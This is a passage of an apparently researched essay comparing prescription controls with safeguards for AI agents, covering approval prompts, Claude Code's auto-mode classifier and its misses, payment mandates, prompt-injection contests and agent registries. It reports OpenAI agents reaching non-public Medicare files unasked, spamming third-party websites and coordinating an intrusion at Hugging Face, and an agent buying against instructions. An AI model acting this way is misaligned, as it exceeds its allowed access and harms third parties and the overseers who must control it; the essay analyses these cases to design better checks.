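Every AI renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, which the FAQ presents as a safeguard that puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor who has no direct contact with the patient and whose only role in the renewal is to be the "named prescriber". The FAQ also describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched", which seems to conflict with the agreement unless the office means that the standards still exist but the state won't enforce them.

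The promise matters most after phase one, when the AI can send a renewal before any doctor has seen it. It makes some sense, because a doctor who never saw a request couldn't have caught the mistake. But then a pharmacist learns very little from the doctor's name on the prescription. At American Pain, Christopher George paid doctors extra to use their licences. A named prescriber who reviews nothing also lets a company use their licence, though openly, with the state's consent and for much safer drugs.

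An injured patient can still sue, since the agreement doesn't limit anyone's legal remedies. But according to the office's memorandum, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed in May that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and drop the cap for renewals. The FAQ now says that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance is a weak guarantee from a young company, which may not have the money to pay a large claim. Doctronic says it has bought a policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

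Mello told Marketplace that the courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a signing doctor is, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Cerebral's clinicians could share the blame with the company, but when no clinician decides the individual case, only the company controls the questions, the thresholds and the software, so it should probably be held responsible for single mistakes as well as patterns of them.

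### Bressman's case for a licence

Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing but argues that Utah should have demanded data on refills before launching the pilot. The main published evidence for Doctronic's AI at that point was a study by the company's own scientists of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a March article in *JAMA Health Forum*, also called the evidence limited. It raised the further concern that patients could miss check-ups, because doctors use an expiring prescription to bring them in.

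Bressman would have AI systems earn a licence, as doctors do. The FDA's device rules suit a program with one narrow job, such as reading one kind of scan, but a generative model can interpret tests, adjust doses and counsel patients. A licence would combine an entry standard with continued monitoring. The tests would have to look for faults that exam questions miss, such as inventing facts or telling patients what they want to hear. Bressman also wants national standards. American medical schools varied enormously until the Flexner Report exposed this in 1910, and Bressman sees the same disorder when companies propose their own benchmarks to one state at a time. The FAQ answers that the office and the licensing division must approve those benchmarks, and that outside evaluators will vet new proposals.

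The weakest part of the Utah pilot is how little anyone knew about the AI's performance before patients used it. A licence would fix that, but it would not replace checks on individual orders. Florida's pill-mill doctors had passed their exams, and a licensed AI with no access to a patient's kidney results would still renew metformin when those results made it unsafe. Utah may try both licensing and order checks. Its slides for the medical board list licensure as one of several long-term models. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training and the state would supervise a "digital residency" before the AI practises alone.

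## Approval prompts for software agents

In the first phase of Utah's pilots, a doctor approves every AI prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Programming agents started out under a similar rule, but the reviewer is the user, who may face hundreds of requests a day. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

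A tool call is only a message, so the application that runs the model can always stop it before the action happens. The application first checks the call against fixed rules, which refuse some actions and allow others. If no rule covers the action, the application shows the user an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse the action, and waits for an answer. The building firm could have one rule that stops its agent from changing its own permissions and another that lets it read invoices, while the owner is asked to approve or refuse each payment.

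An approval prompt covers one action at a time, so it is the closest thing to a prescription in ordinary software. But no second person checks the approval, as a pharmacist checks a prescription. The person who approves the action is usually the person who wanted the work done, and anyone else the action might harm has no say.

### Sorting actions by possible damage

Nobody could usefully approve everything an agent does, so developers sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether that damage is reversible. Anthropic grades past sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking the company's entire source code scores 10.

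The sorting that happens before an action is cruder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the agent can read and search files freely, because neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect and reverse the edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. Most other actions go to a second AI model, a classifier, which decides whether to block them. The classifier applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, switching off logs or sending internal data to outsiders.

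PegasusAI Studio, a website through which scientists run large computations on shared research computers, separates riskier actions from the rest in nearly the same way but has a person decide on the riskier ones. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of autonomy in *Pegasus AI Studio*. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it acts but must ask before riskier steps. At "autopilot", it never asks.

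| Action | Claude Code, original default | Claude Code, auto mode | PegasusAI Studio, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the user's files or logs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Editing files in the project | Asks the user | Runs | Runs |
| Changing files elsewhere | Asks the user | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| Routine shell commands | Asks the user | Classifier decides, unless a narrow rule allows the command | Asks, unless the user has turned this off |
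| Sending a job to shared computers | Asks the user | Classifier decides | Always asks |

Studio always requires approval for changes elsewhere in the user's files because the agent could otherwise loosen its own permission settings. Thareja and colleagues give no separate reason for always requiring approval for job submissions, but one submission can start hundreds of jobs on shared machines.

In one case, a user's reconstruction of the first black hole image failed twice. The agent found the cause, rebuilt faulty software with the user's approval and resubmitted the jobs. All 55 succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, so a few well-placed prompts needn't slow the work much.

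Studio has not moved any type of action to autopilot. Thareja and colleagues first want evidence that an agent can carry out that type of action reliably without human correction. After a failed run and a retry, Studio asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem, but there was no such feedback to evaluate when they wrote, and Studio's users were mainly its own developers and their collaborators. This is more cautious than Utah's approach, in which a drug group can move to the next stage after 250 reviews. But Studio has no published threshold, so it is hard to say what evidence would be enough.

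A list of action types also leaves out context. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak, so Claude Code's classifier now checks the destination.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's count in August 2026. Its earlier figure was 93%. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing many harmless ones.

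The percentage alone doesn't prove this, because a careful user whose agent proposed mostly safe commands would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they evidently read some things. But someone can reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of how they treat a dangerous command.

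In a more informative, controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

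Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. Some may not have recognised the danger, and none had their own work at stake. People working on their own projects might do better, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

People also turn off the prompts as they gain experience. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, summarised by jc-aiwiki, the use of full automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. The rate of user interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users step in when something seems unusual.

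They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work. Anthropic cautions that some of the change may only reflect users adjusting the default settings to their preferences, according to *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study. Either way, watching works best against harm that develops slowly, since users usually notice something like a deletion too late.

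Others keep the prompts but write rules that prevent most of them from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because such a program can do nearly anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Kentucky's doctors couldn't legally skip their database search, and the trouble of doing it led them to drop the prescriptions that mattered least. A Claude Code user who finds the check troublesome can drop the check instead.

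### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to software. On August 14, 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files or web pages the agent has read, which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

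Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the sessions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that its business customers complete about 25% more code changes with auto mode on.

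Anthropic also published a less flattering test, using 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, which Anthropic calls "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, although its own experiment suggests that careful review is rare.

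In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not obviously agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history, and neither has a user who approved a similar action an hour ago. A better classifier might interpret such evidence more accurately, but a more precise record of what the user approved would leave less to interpret.

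### Rules outside the model

A conventional program can also check an agent's actions against fixed limits, with no language model involved. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes such a system, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. Before each tool call, the application pauses while a separate program works through a short series of tests:

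1. Is the passport active?
2. Does it include this kind of action?
3. Is there a policy for the action?
4. Has the passport's holder passed strict enough identity checks?
5. Do the details, such as the amount and the currency, stay within the limits?

The program refuses the call if any answer is no, or if the service is unavailable, though an operator can change the latter setting. The same inputs always produce the same decision, even if someone has manipulated the model into requesting a bad payment. The program signs a record of every decision. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding the time to reach the server.

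Uchibeke tested the design in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded under the most permissive policy, and none of 879 succeeded under the strictest.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. The paper describes the strictest policy in one place as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would block every payment, including fraudulent ones. Elsewhere it says the policy allowed transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which would have been a harder test. Either way, the contest didn't measure how well the rules separate good payments from bad ones. Participants also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. The results do support the narrower point that persuading the model isn't enough when a program the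 model can't influence makes the decision.

The passport, like the access tokens in the Model Context Protocol, resembles a DEA registration more than a prescription. The paper's example allows charges of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. It would allow the building firm's $4,800 payment even if the money was going to a thief, unless the passport also listed the accounts the agent could pay.

The version that Uchibeke tested also checked each call separately, so it could miss several small transfers that together exceeded a limit. A planned version will keep running totals. The specification includes a way to send doubtful calls to a person, but the software didn't yet support it.

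### Approval for one exact action

Even a careful approval can fail if the agent then does something slightly different, or does the same thing after the facts have changed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose rules for tying an approval to the final action. The agent must first fill in every detail that affects the result, such as the recipient and the amount. Only then does a program decide whether to allow the action. In slightly simplified notation, the decision is a function:

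Γ(*K*, *P*, *I*, *x*, *E*, *C*, *t*) = (*d*, *r*, *π*)

Here *K* is a set of basic rules, *P* the organisation's current operating rules, *I* a record of what the user asked for, and *x* the completed action. *E* is the evidence, *C* the circumstances and *t* the time. The function returns a decision *d*, a reason *r* and a derivation *π*, which another program can check. The operating rules can add to the basic rules but can't weaken them. Evidence that is missing, expired or contradictory never counts in favour of the action.

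Each decision depends on the evidence, the circumstances and the time, so an action approved on Monday may be refused on Wednesday. A positive decision therefore doesn't itself authorize the action. It supports a separate "execution grant" for that one action, and the system checks current conditions again when the agent tries to use the grant. A grant works only once, and it can also expire or be revoked.

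Suppose the building firm's owner approves a $4,800 payment to the timber supplier on Monday, and on Wednesday the supplier reports that criminals have taken over its bank account. The payment still matches what the owner approved, but the evidence behind the approval is no longer valid, so the bank should refuse the grant and ask for a new decision. Changing the quantity on an electronic prescription after signing cancels it, but a change in the patient's health doesn't.

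Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, built a small prototype for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 requests at once to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. An agent that retried after a slow connection would therefore not pay the supplier twice.

The design doesn't establish that the evidence is true or that the record of the user's intent is correct, so a forged invoice could still get through. It also doesn't rule out the agent having another way to move the money.

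Expiry rules can also be too strict. If every small change in circumstances cancelled an approval, the owner would see more prompts and probably read each one less carefully. An approval should be cancelled only by changes that could reasonably affect the decision, such as a new account number or a disputed invoice.

### Undoing an action

For some actions, the agent can work provisionally on a copy or in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Someone then compares the result with the original and accepts or discards it. Version control makes this easy for code. The reviewer also has one finished change to read instead of fifty separate commands, though a tired reviewer can still skim it.

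Rollback restores only what the system has saved. A programmer's latest edits may not be in the version history yet, so Claude Code's classifier now gets information about the project's state before a command that could discard those edits.

Actions that reach other people are harder to take back. Nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked password, and a thief may have emptied the receiving account before the building firm notices that its $4,800 has gone. A bank could hold each payment for a day, but somebody would still have to spot the mistake in that time. A sandbox doesn't solve the problem either. As Uchibeke points out, a sandbox that lets an agent reach a payment service can't detect that a $500 charge exceeds the firm's $100 limit.

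In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted material on other people's websites during training and evaluation. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company calls this "agent spam" and acknowledges that the posts may alter information on those sites and require cleanup. Discarding OpenAI's own copy of a training run would not repair the websites.

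### The Medicare statistics portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files behind an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the agent was supposed to be researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes an agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. (The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, at first gave the date as July 18.)

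The damage was small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" but objected that the agent "wasn't asked to" get it.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The notice was an email to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

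An approval prompt would probably not have prevented this. People can't approve every step in billions of runs. Even if somebody at OpenAI had been watching this run, they would have had no right to approve actions on an Australian government computer, and little to lose by approving them. The request might not have looked alarming, since the agent was gathering statistics. Letting agents read freely makes sense for a user's own files, but reading someone else's non-public files can do harm even if the agent changes nothing.

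Checks on the user's side can still give other people some protection. Claude Code's default rules are meant to block some actions that reach systems the user hasn't marked as trusted, and a similar rule might have stopped OpenAI's agent. But Services Australia could not tell whether OpenAI had such a rule or had switched it on. A pharmacist would be in the same position if each doctor's office procedures were the only safeguard against bad prescriptions.

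The threat of punishment may not help much. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". A prosecution could be difficult if the relevant offence requires intent, as drug trafficking by a doctor does in the United States after *Ruan*.

Australia's case was one of many. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity. It considered an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the most severe. These organisations were in effect the executing parties, since the actions took place on their systems, but nobody had asked them to agree.

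The Australian government has since closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. Requiring agents to show a permit there might not have been enough, because an agent that gets in through a security flaw never has to show one. A pharmacist can refuse a bad order only because the drugs are locked up, whereas the portal's non-public files were not secure.

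## Payment mandates and registers for AI agents

A shop or bank can normally withhold the goods or money from an agent, which the owner of the Medicare portal could not do. But it has to know whether the agent's user authorised the purchase. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, because the retailer never saw the instruction, only a valid access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier.

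Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to attach the user's limits to the order. Google announced it in September 2025, and the current version is 0.2. Its main record is the "mandate", a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay for. A mandate for one purchase is a permit, and it is closer to a prescription than are the access tokens and passports that other agent systems use.

### A pair of sneakers for $199

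AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of the specification, includes an example of a $199 card payment. This is consistent with an example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, in which a user wants to buy a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers as soon as they go on sale but won't be at the computer.

The agent first drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits for a future purchase. One limits the purchase to a single pair of these sneakers from one named shop. The other limits the payment to at most $200, made to the same shop within one hour. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandates couldn't use them without the matching private key.

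The user then reads and approves the limits on a "trusted surface", AP2's term for a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model. AP2's designers treat every agent as a possible attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page takes control of an agent. An agent that controlled the approval screen could show the user a limit of $200 and submit one of $2,000.

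AP2 allows either the user or the agent's provider to sign the mandate. Users sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer. Providers sign once the user has approved, which appears to be how the $199 example works. Provider signing spares users from having to get a credential, but the shop and the bank must then rely solely on the provider's word that the user agreed. This is like a prescribing-software company signing orders on a doctor's behalf after the doctor clicks a button.

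In the example, when the sneakers go on sale, the shop sends the agent a signed order with the item and the price. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for the order and one for the $199 payment. Both contain a code computed from the shop's order, so nobody can use them to pay for a different order. The agent signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the open one was signed. Several companies then check the mandates under rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

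| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| The credential provider, such as a digital wallet | A trusted party signed the payment mandate, and $199 to this shop is within its limits |
| The card network, if it takes part | The same |
| The shop | The order is the one it sent, and the agent may buy these goods |
| The shop's payment processor | The wallet released this payment for this order |

If the first check succeeds, the wallet releases a payment token, and the agent passes it to the shop. The companies return signed receipts at the end. All the checks must run in ordinary code, and a limit the checking software doesn't recognise counts as a failure.

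AP2 is simpler when the user is present. The user sees the finished order and approves it directly, much as online shoppers already do.

Mandates can also set other limits, such as which cards the agent may use, on which dates it may pay, how often it may repeat a payment and how much it may spend in total. The format is still rough. The specification defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50, which is evidently in dollars, and a bank that confused the two would misread the limit by a factor of a hundred.

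Reuse is a more serious weakness. A manipulated agent could take the $200 mandate and sign two orders for $199 each. AP2 forbids this, but the rule applies to the agent's side. Wallets, networks and processors "may" reject the second payment but don't have to. Wu and colleagues' execution grants are stricter, because the system that carries out the payment accepts each grant only once. Total budgets have a similar problem. If the agent can choose between cards from two wallets, each wallet may record only its own share of the spending, just as each opioid distributor saw only its own share of a pharmacy's orders.

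AP2 also allows one company to take several or all of these roles. The agent's provider could run both the approval screen and the wallet, in which case the wallet's check would be done by the same company that provides the agent.

### Who bears a loss

AP2 doesn't settle who pays when a purchase goes wrong. Card networks would decide disputes under their own rules, with the mandates and receipts as evidence. If the agent had paid $250 for the sneakers, the signed records would show that the wallet had let through a payment above the limit, which should make the dispute fairly easy to decide.

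If the user had instead approved any of ten pairs for up to $200, and hidden text on the shop's website led the agent to choose the worst one, every check would succeed. AP2's designers accept this risk and rely on the limits to cap the damage, here at $200. The mandate might also make the user's complaint harder to win, since the shop could prove that the user had approved that pair. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how the parties to a dispute would obtain them.

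The buyer in the shirt example would be better off under AP2, but only if the shop demanded a mandate, which the agent would not have had. Under AP2, a shop that doesn't support mandates can tell the agent so, and the agent may then use the ordinary checkout. If the agent has the user's password, the shop can't distinguish it from the user.

### Card networks and rival protocols

Hardly anyone used AP2 in its first year. Lumar (2026), which rates how ready websites are for agents, found no verified live use by a third party as of July 28. On November 17, Google began to let its Gemini app pay through AP2, starting in the United States. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app has more than a billion monthly users and pays with tokenised cards, which replace the real card number with a substitute. Gemini can also sign into websites with stored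 passwords, so it can act with or without a mandate.

This is still mostly Google using its own protocol, although it gave up ownership of AP2 in April 2026 by donating it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards. Google says in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that this will keep AP2 independent of any one platform. Google Wallet has also added a page where users can see what Gemini has bought, according to Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*. The page can help users notice an unwanted purchase, but only after the agent has made it.

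In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard scheme designed to work with AP2. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes it as a tamper-proof log of actions that the user authorised. On that description, Verifiable Intent is mainly a record for settling disputes, whereas the wallet and the shop must check an AP2 mandate before the sale. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard also wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of the cards that consumers have already chosen. Consumers would keep their rewards, and Mastercard would remain part of the transaction.

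EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is planning Intent Services, which would work more like a monitoring database. The companies involved in a payment could register what the consumer had authorised and look it up before, during and after the transaction. In AP2, the agent carries the mandate to whoever needs to see it. A shared record could be easier to update if the user changed their mind, whereas AP2 relies largely on mandates expiring quickly. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo may also develop "know your agent" checks to identify the agent. In a PYMNTS survey, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

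Shops may have to support several of these systems. In October, Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart announced a Personal Agent Protocol, although Stripe and Shopify had already joined a rival protocol that Visa runs (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). Visa also has a wallet for agents, Visa CLI, and PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) covers a new version from November. A payment credential can partly serve as a register, since it can usually be traced to a cardholder whom a bank has already identified.

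### The AI AGENT Act

A mandate covers what an agent may do in one purchase. It does not show that the company behind the agent is honest or competent. AP2 leaves shops and others to decide which agents to trust, and a public register could help them do so.

On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, which would create a register for AI agents. It was then pending before the Senate's commerce committee. The bill is mainly about competition. It would give people a right to send an agent of their choice to large online platforms, and the platforms would have to give outside agents the same access as their own. Warner's June draft defined a large platform as one with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026).

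In exchange, the companies that provide agents would take on duties, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The authority a user grants would have to be limited and revocable. The agent would have to follow the user's instructions, avoid dealing for its provider's benefit and keep auditable real-time records. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking the rules and seek civil penalties, potentially for each user affected. NIST would find or write technical standards for granting and withdrawing authority and for checking whether an agent is registered.

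The bill would therefore register the company, an approach DEA proposed for telehealth platforms and then dropped. Removal would be a powerful penalty because it would shut all of a provider's agents out of every large platform. It would also cut off users who had done nothing wrong, possibly halfway through a task, so the FTC might hesitate to use it against a popular provider.

The bill has some large gaps. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it doesn't cover agents that control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. An unregistered agent could presumably keep working that way. The bill also doesn't specify who bears the loss when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority, or when an agent's agreement legally binds its user. Luitel adds that it doesn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the agent's action and to the retailer's and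 payment service's files. In the shirt example, even if the provider kept perfect records, the retailer wouldn't have known about the instruction before the sale.

A register also has little effect unless people check it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes making this check a legal duty for anyone who does business with an agent. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, as do banks if they don't check that a business is registered. Removing an agent from the register would then work as an "off-switch", because soon nobody would be willing to deal with it. The government wouldn't have to find the agent or the computer it runs on.

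### Identifiers that lead back to a person

A public register of every agent and its owner would expose a lot about people's lives. To avoid this, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that each agent register with a third-party registry, which would record the person or company responsible for it. The agent would then get a pseudonymous identifier. Like a licence plate, it would mean nothing to most people who see it but would let someone with a good reason find the owner. The proposal came out of an August workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies.

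If a building firm's agent orders timber and the firm never pays, the supplier can take its claim to the registry, even though it has only the identifier. A neutral third party could hold sensitive details and release them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

The registry would also hold a profile of each agent, listing the models it uses, its test results, its provider, its principal and the scope of its authority. Counterparties would ask for more of this information when the risk was higher. A shop selling a shirt might ask for nothing, or check only that an identifier exists. A bank might ask who the principal was before letting an agent transfer a large sum. Hadfield and colleagues would also require more information for opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. US drug schedules similarly place stricter controls on riskier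 drugs.

Hadfield and colleagues think this could start without any new law or government body, and they make verification optional. That makes it easier to start but weaker, because removing an agent from the registry does little to stop it if shops can ignore identity entirely. According to Hadfield's own paper, a private registry can govern relations among its members, but people outside it need a public one. A voluntary registry is probably best as a first stage, with a legal duty to check added for the riskier acts.

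The proposal calls the agent's identifier "pairwise", which normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same agent. This prevents two shops from combining what they know about a customer, but it would also prevent banks from calculating the shared total they need to catch an agent that splits its payments among them. The registry could link the identifiers and supply that total, but it would then have to collect much more information about what agents do.

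### Copies, splits and mergers

A doctor's registration belongs to one person, who can only be in one place at a time, but an agent can run as many identical copies, split into versions that develop separately, or merge with another agent. Hadfield and colleagues say that an identifier system must track an agent's ancestry and permissions and work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years, but they don't explain how it could do this.

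Davis Wright Tremaine, citing an investigation by the research group METR, reports that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. Knowing which agent did what hardly matters for deciding who should be held responsible, because all of them were OpenAI's, but it matters more for stopping an attack or working out which permissions the agents used.

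A register should assign responsibility to the principal and the provider and list individual agents under them. Otherwise, the owner of a removed agent could immediately start an identical copy.

Permissions need different rules from responsibility. If an agent with a $200 mandate makes nine copies of itself, all ten agents should share the original $200. AP2 partly addresses this. Its documentation suggests that ordinary software should check each payment mandate before the agent's key signs it. The ten agents would then have to go through the same software, which could track their total spending. This wouldn't work if each copy had the key too. AP2 doesn't yet cover one agent passing its authority to another, which Warner's draft would have forbidden without the user's express permission.

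Mergers are harder because combining two reasonable permissions can create a new risk. If one agent may read a firm's bank statements and another may email strangers, a merged agent with both permissions could send the statements to a thief. A cautious rule would let the merged agent keep only the permissions that both original agents had, and make it ask the principal for anything more. Neither AP2 nor Hadfield and colleagues' proposal contains such a rule.

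### Applying for a more dangerous model

Registration can also apply to the users of an AI system. Anthropic requires organisations to apply for access to Claude Mythos, which has more dangerous capabilities than its generally available models. This resembles a DEA registration because Anthropic approves the applicant, not each request. A dishonest employee could still misuse an approved organisation's access, or a thief could steal its login, as happened to doctors with electronic prescribing accounts.

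A developer that runs a model on its own computers has some advantages over DEA, because it can monitor requests as they arrive and cut off a user immediately. But unlike DEA, it profits from the customers it approves. A doctor whom DEA rejects also has a right to a hearing, which a company's applicants may not have.

### Privacy, gatekeeping and cryptocurrency

Registers and mandates could reveal what people buy, whom they pay and what they ask their agents to do. Pseudonymous identifiers are one safeguard. Under AP2, the shop sees the mandate for the goods, the wallet and the card network see the mandate for the payment, and the agent must show each of them only the limits that apply to the sale. If a user has approved ten shops, the shop that makes the sale needn't learn about the other nine. These measures protect people better from shops than from the registry's operator, who could still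 lose the data to a hacker or use it for other purposes. Hadfield and colleagues want the registry to collect little data and have clear rules on who may see it. They also point out that identity systems can burden people who don't use agents, if websites start to demand proof that a visitor is human.

Gatekeeping is a more immediate worry, because the companies that decide which agents to trust often have agents of their own. Under AP2's simpler arrangement, shops and wallets keep lists of trusted agent providers. Google would be on most lists, while a small developer might have to persuade each company separately. AP2's other arrangement avoids this by letting any agent carry a mandate that the user signed with an outside credential. Warner's bill goes further and forbids large platforms to favour their own agents. A platform could still refuse an agent on security grounds, but it would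 have to report the refusal to the FTC, and the provider could appeal.

That seems a good answer for large platforms, although it depends on the FTC distinguishing real security concerns from excuses. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that forcing platforms to admit outside agents could give attackers more ways in. Registration and certification would also cost a small provider proportionally more than a large one.

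The objection about cryptocurrency is the hardest to answer. If banks demanded identification, an agent could switch to cryptocurrency, which it can hold without a bank, much as some customers of Florida's pain clinics switched to heroin. Hadfield and colleagues consider this route particularly dangerous because almost anyone can use it, nobody has to give a name, and payments can't be reversed. They think extending identity checks across the whole economy would be burdensome and hard to enforce. As a starting point, they suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to.

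This would help with an ordinary agent that starts using cryptocurrency because it is convenient. It would do little about a criminal, who can simply tell the agent to use it, or about a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. It is also weakest against the agents that worry Hadfield and colleagues most, since an agent that ignores its developer's other rules may ignore this one.

Permits could still cover some cryptocurrency payments. AP2's design has supported cryptocurrency from the start, so these payments can carry a mandate too. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that in November the exchange Coinbase gave customers more control over how their agents trade. PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026) reports that in October Circle, which issues a digital currency, and the identity company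 Proof announced a demonstration of identity and payment protocols working together. Companies like these could check an agent's authority when it buys cryptocurrency or exchanges it for ordinary money. They couldn't check direct payments between private wallets, and an agent that found sellers willing to accept such payments might never need an exchange.

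## A permit for one kind of agent action

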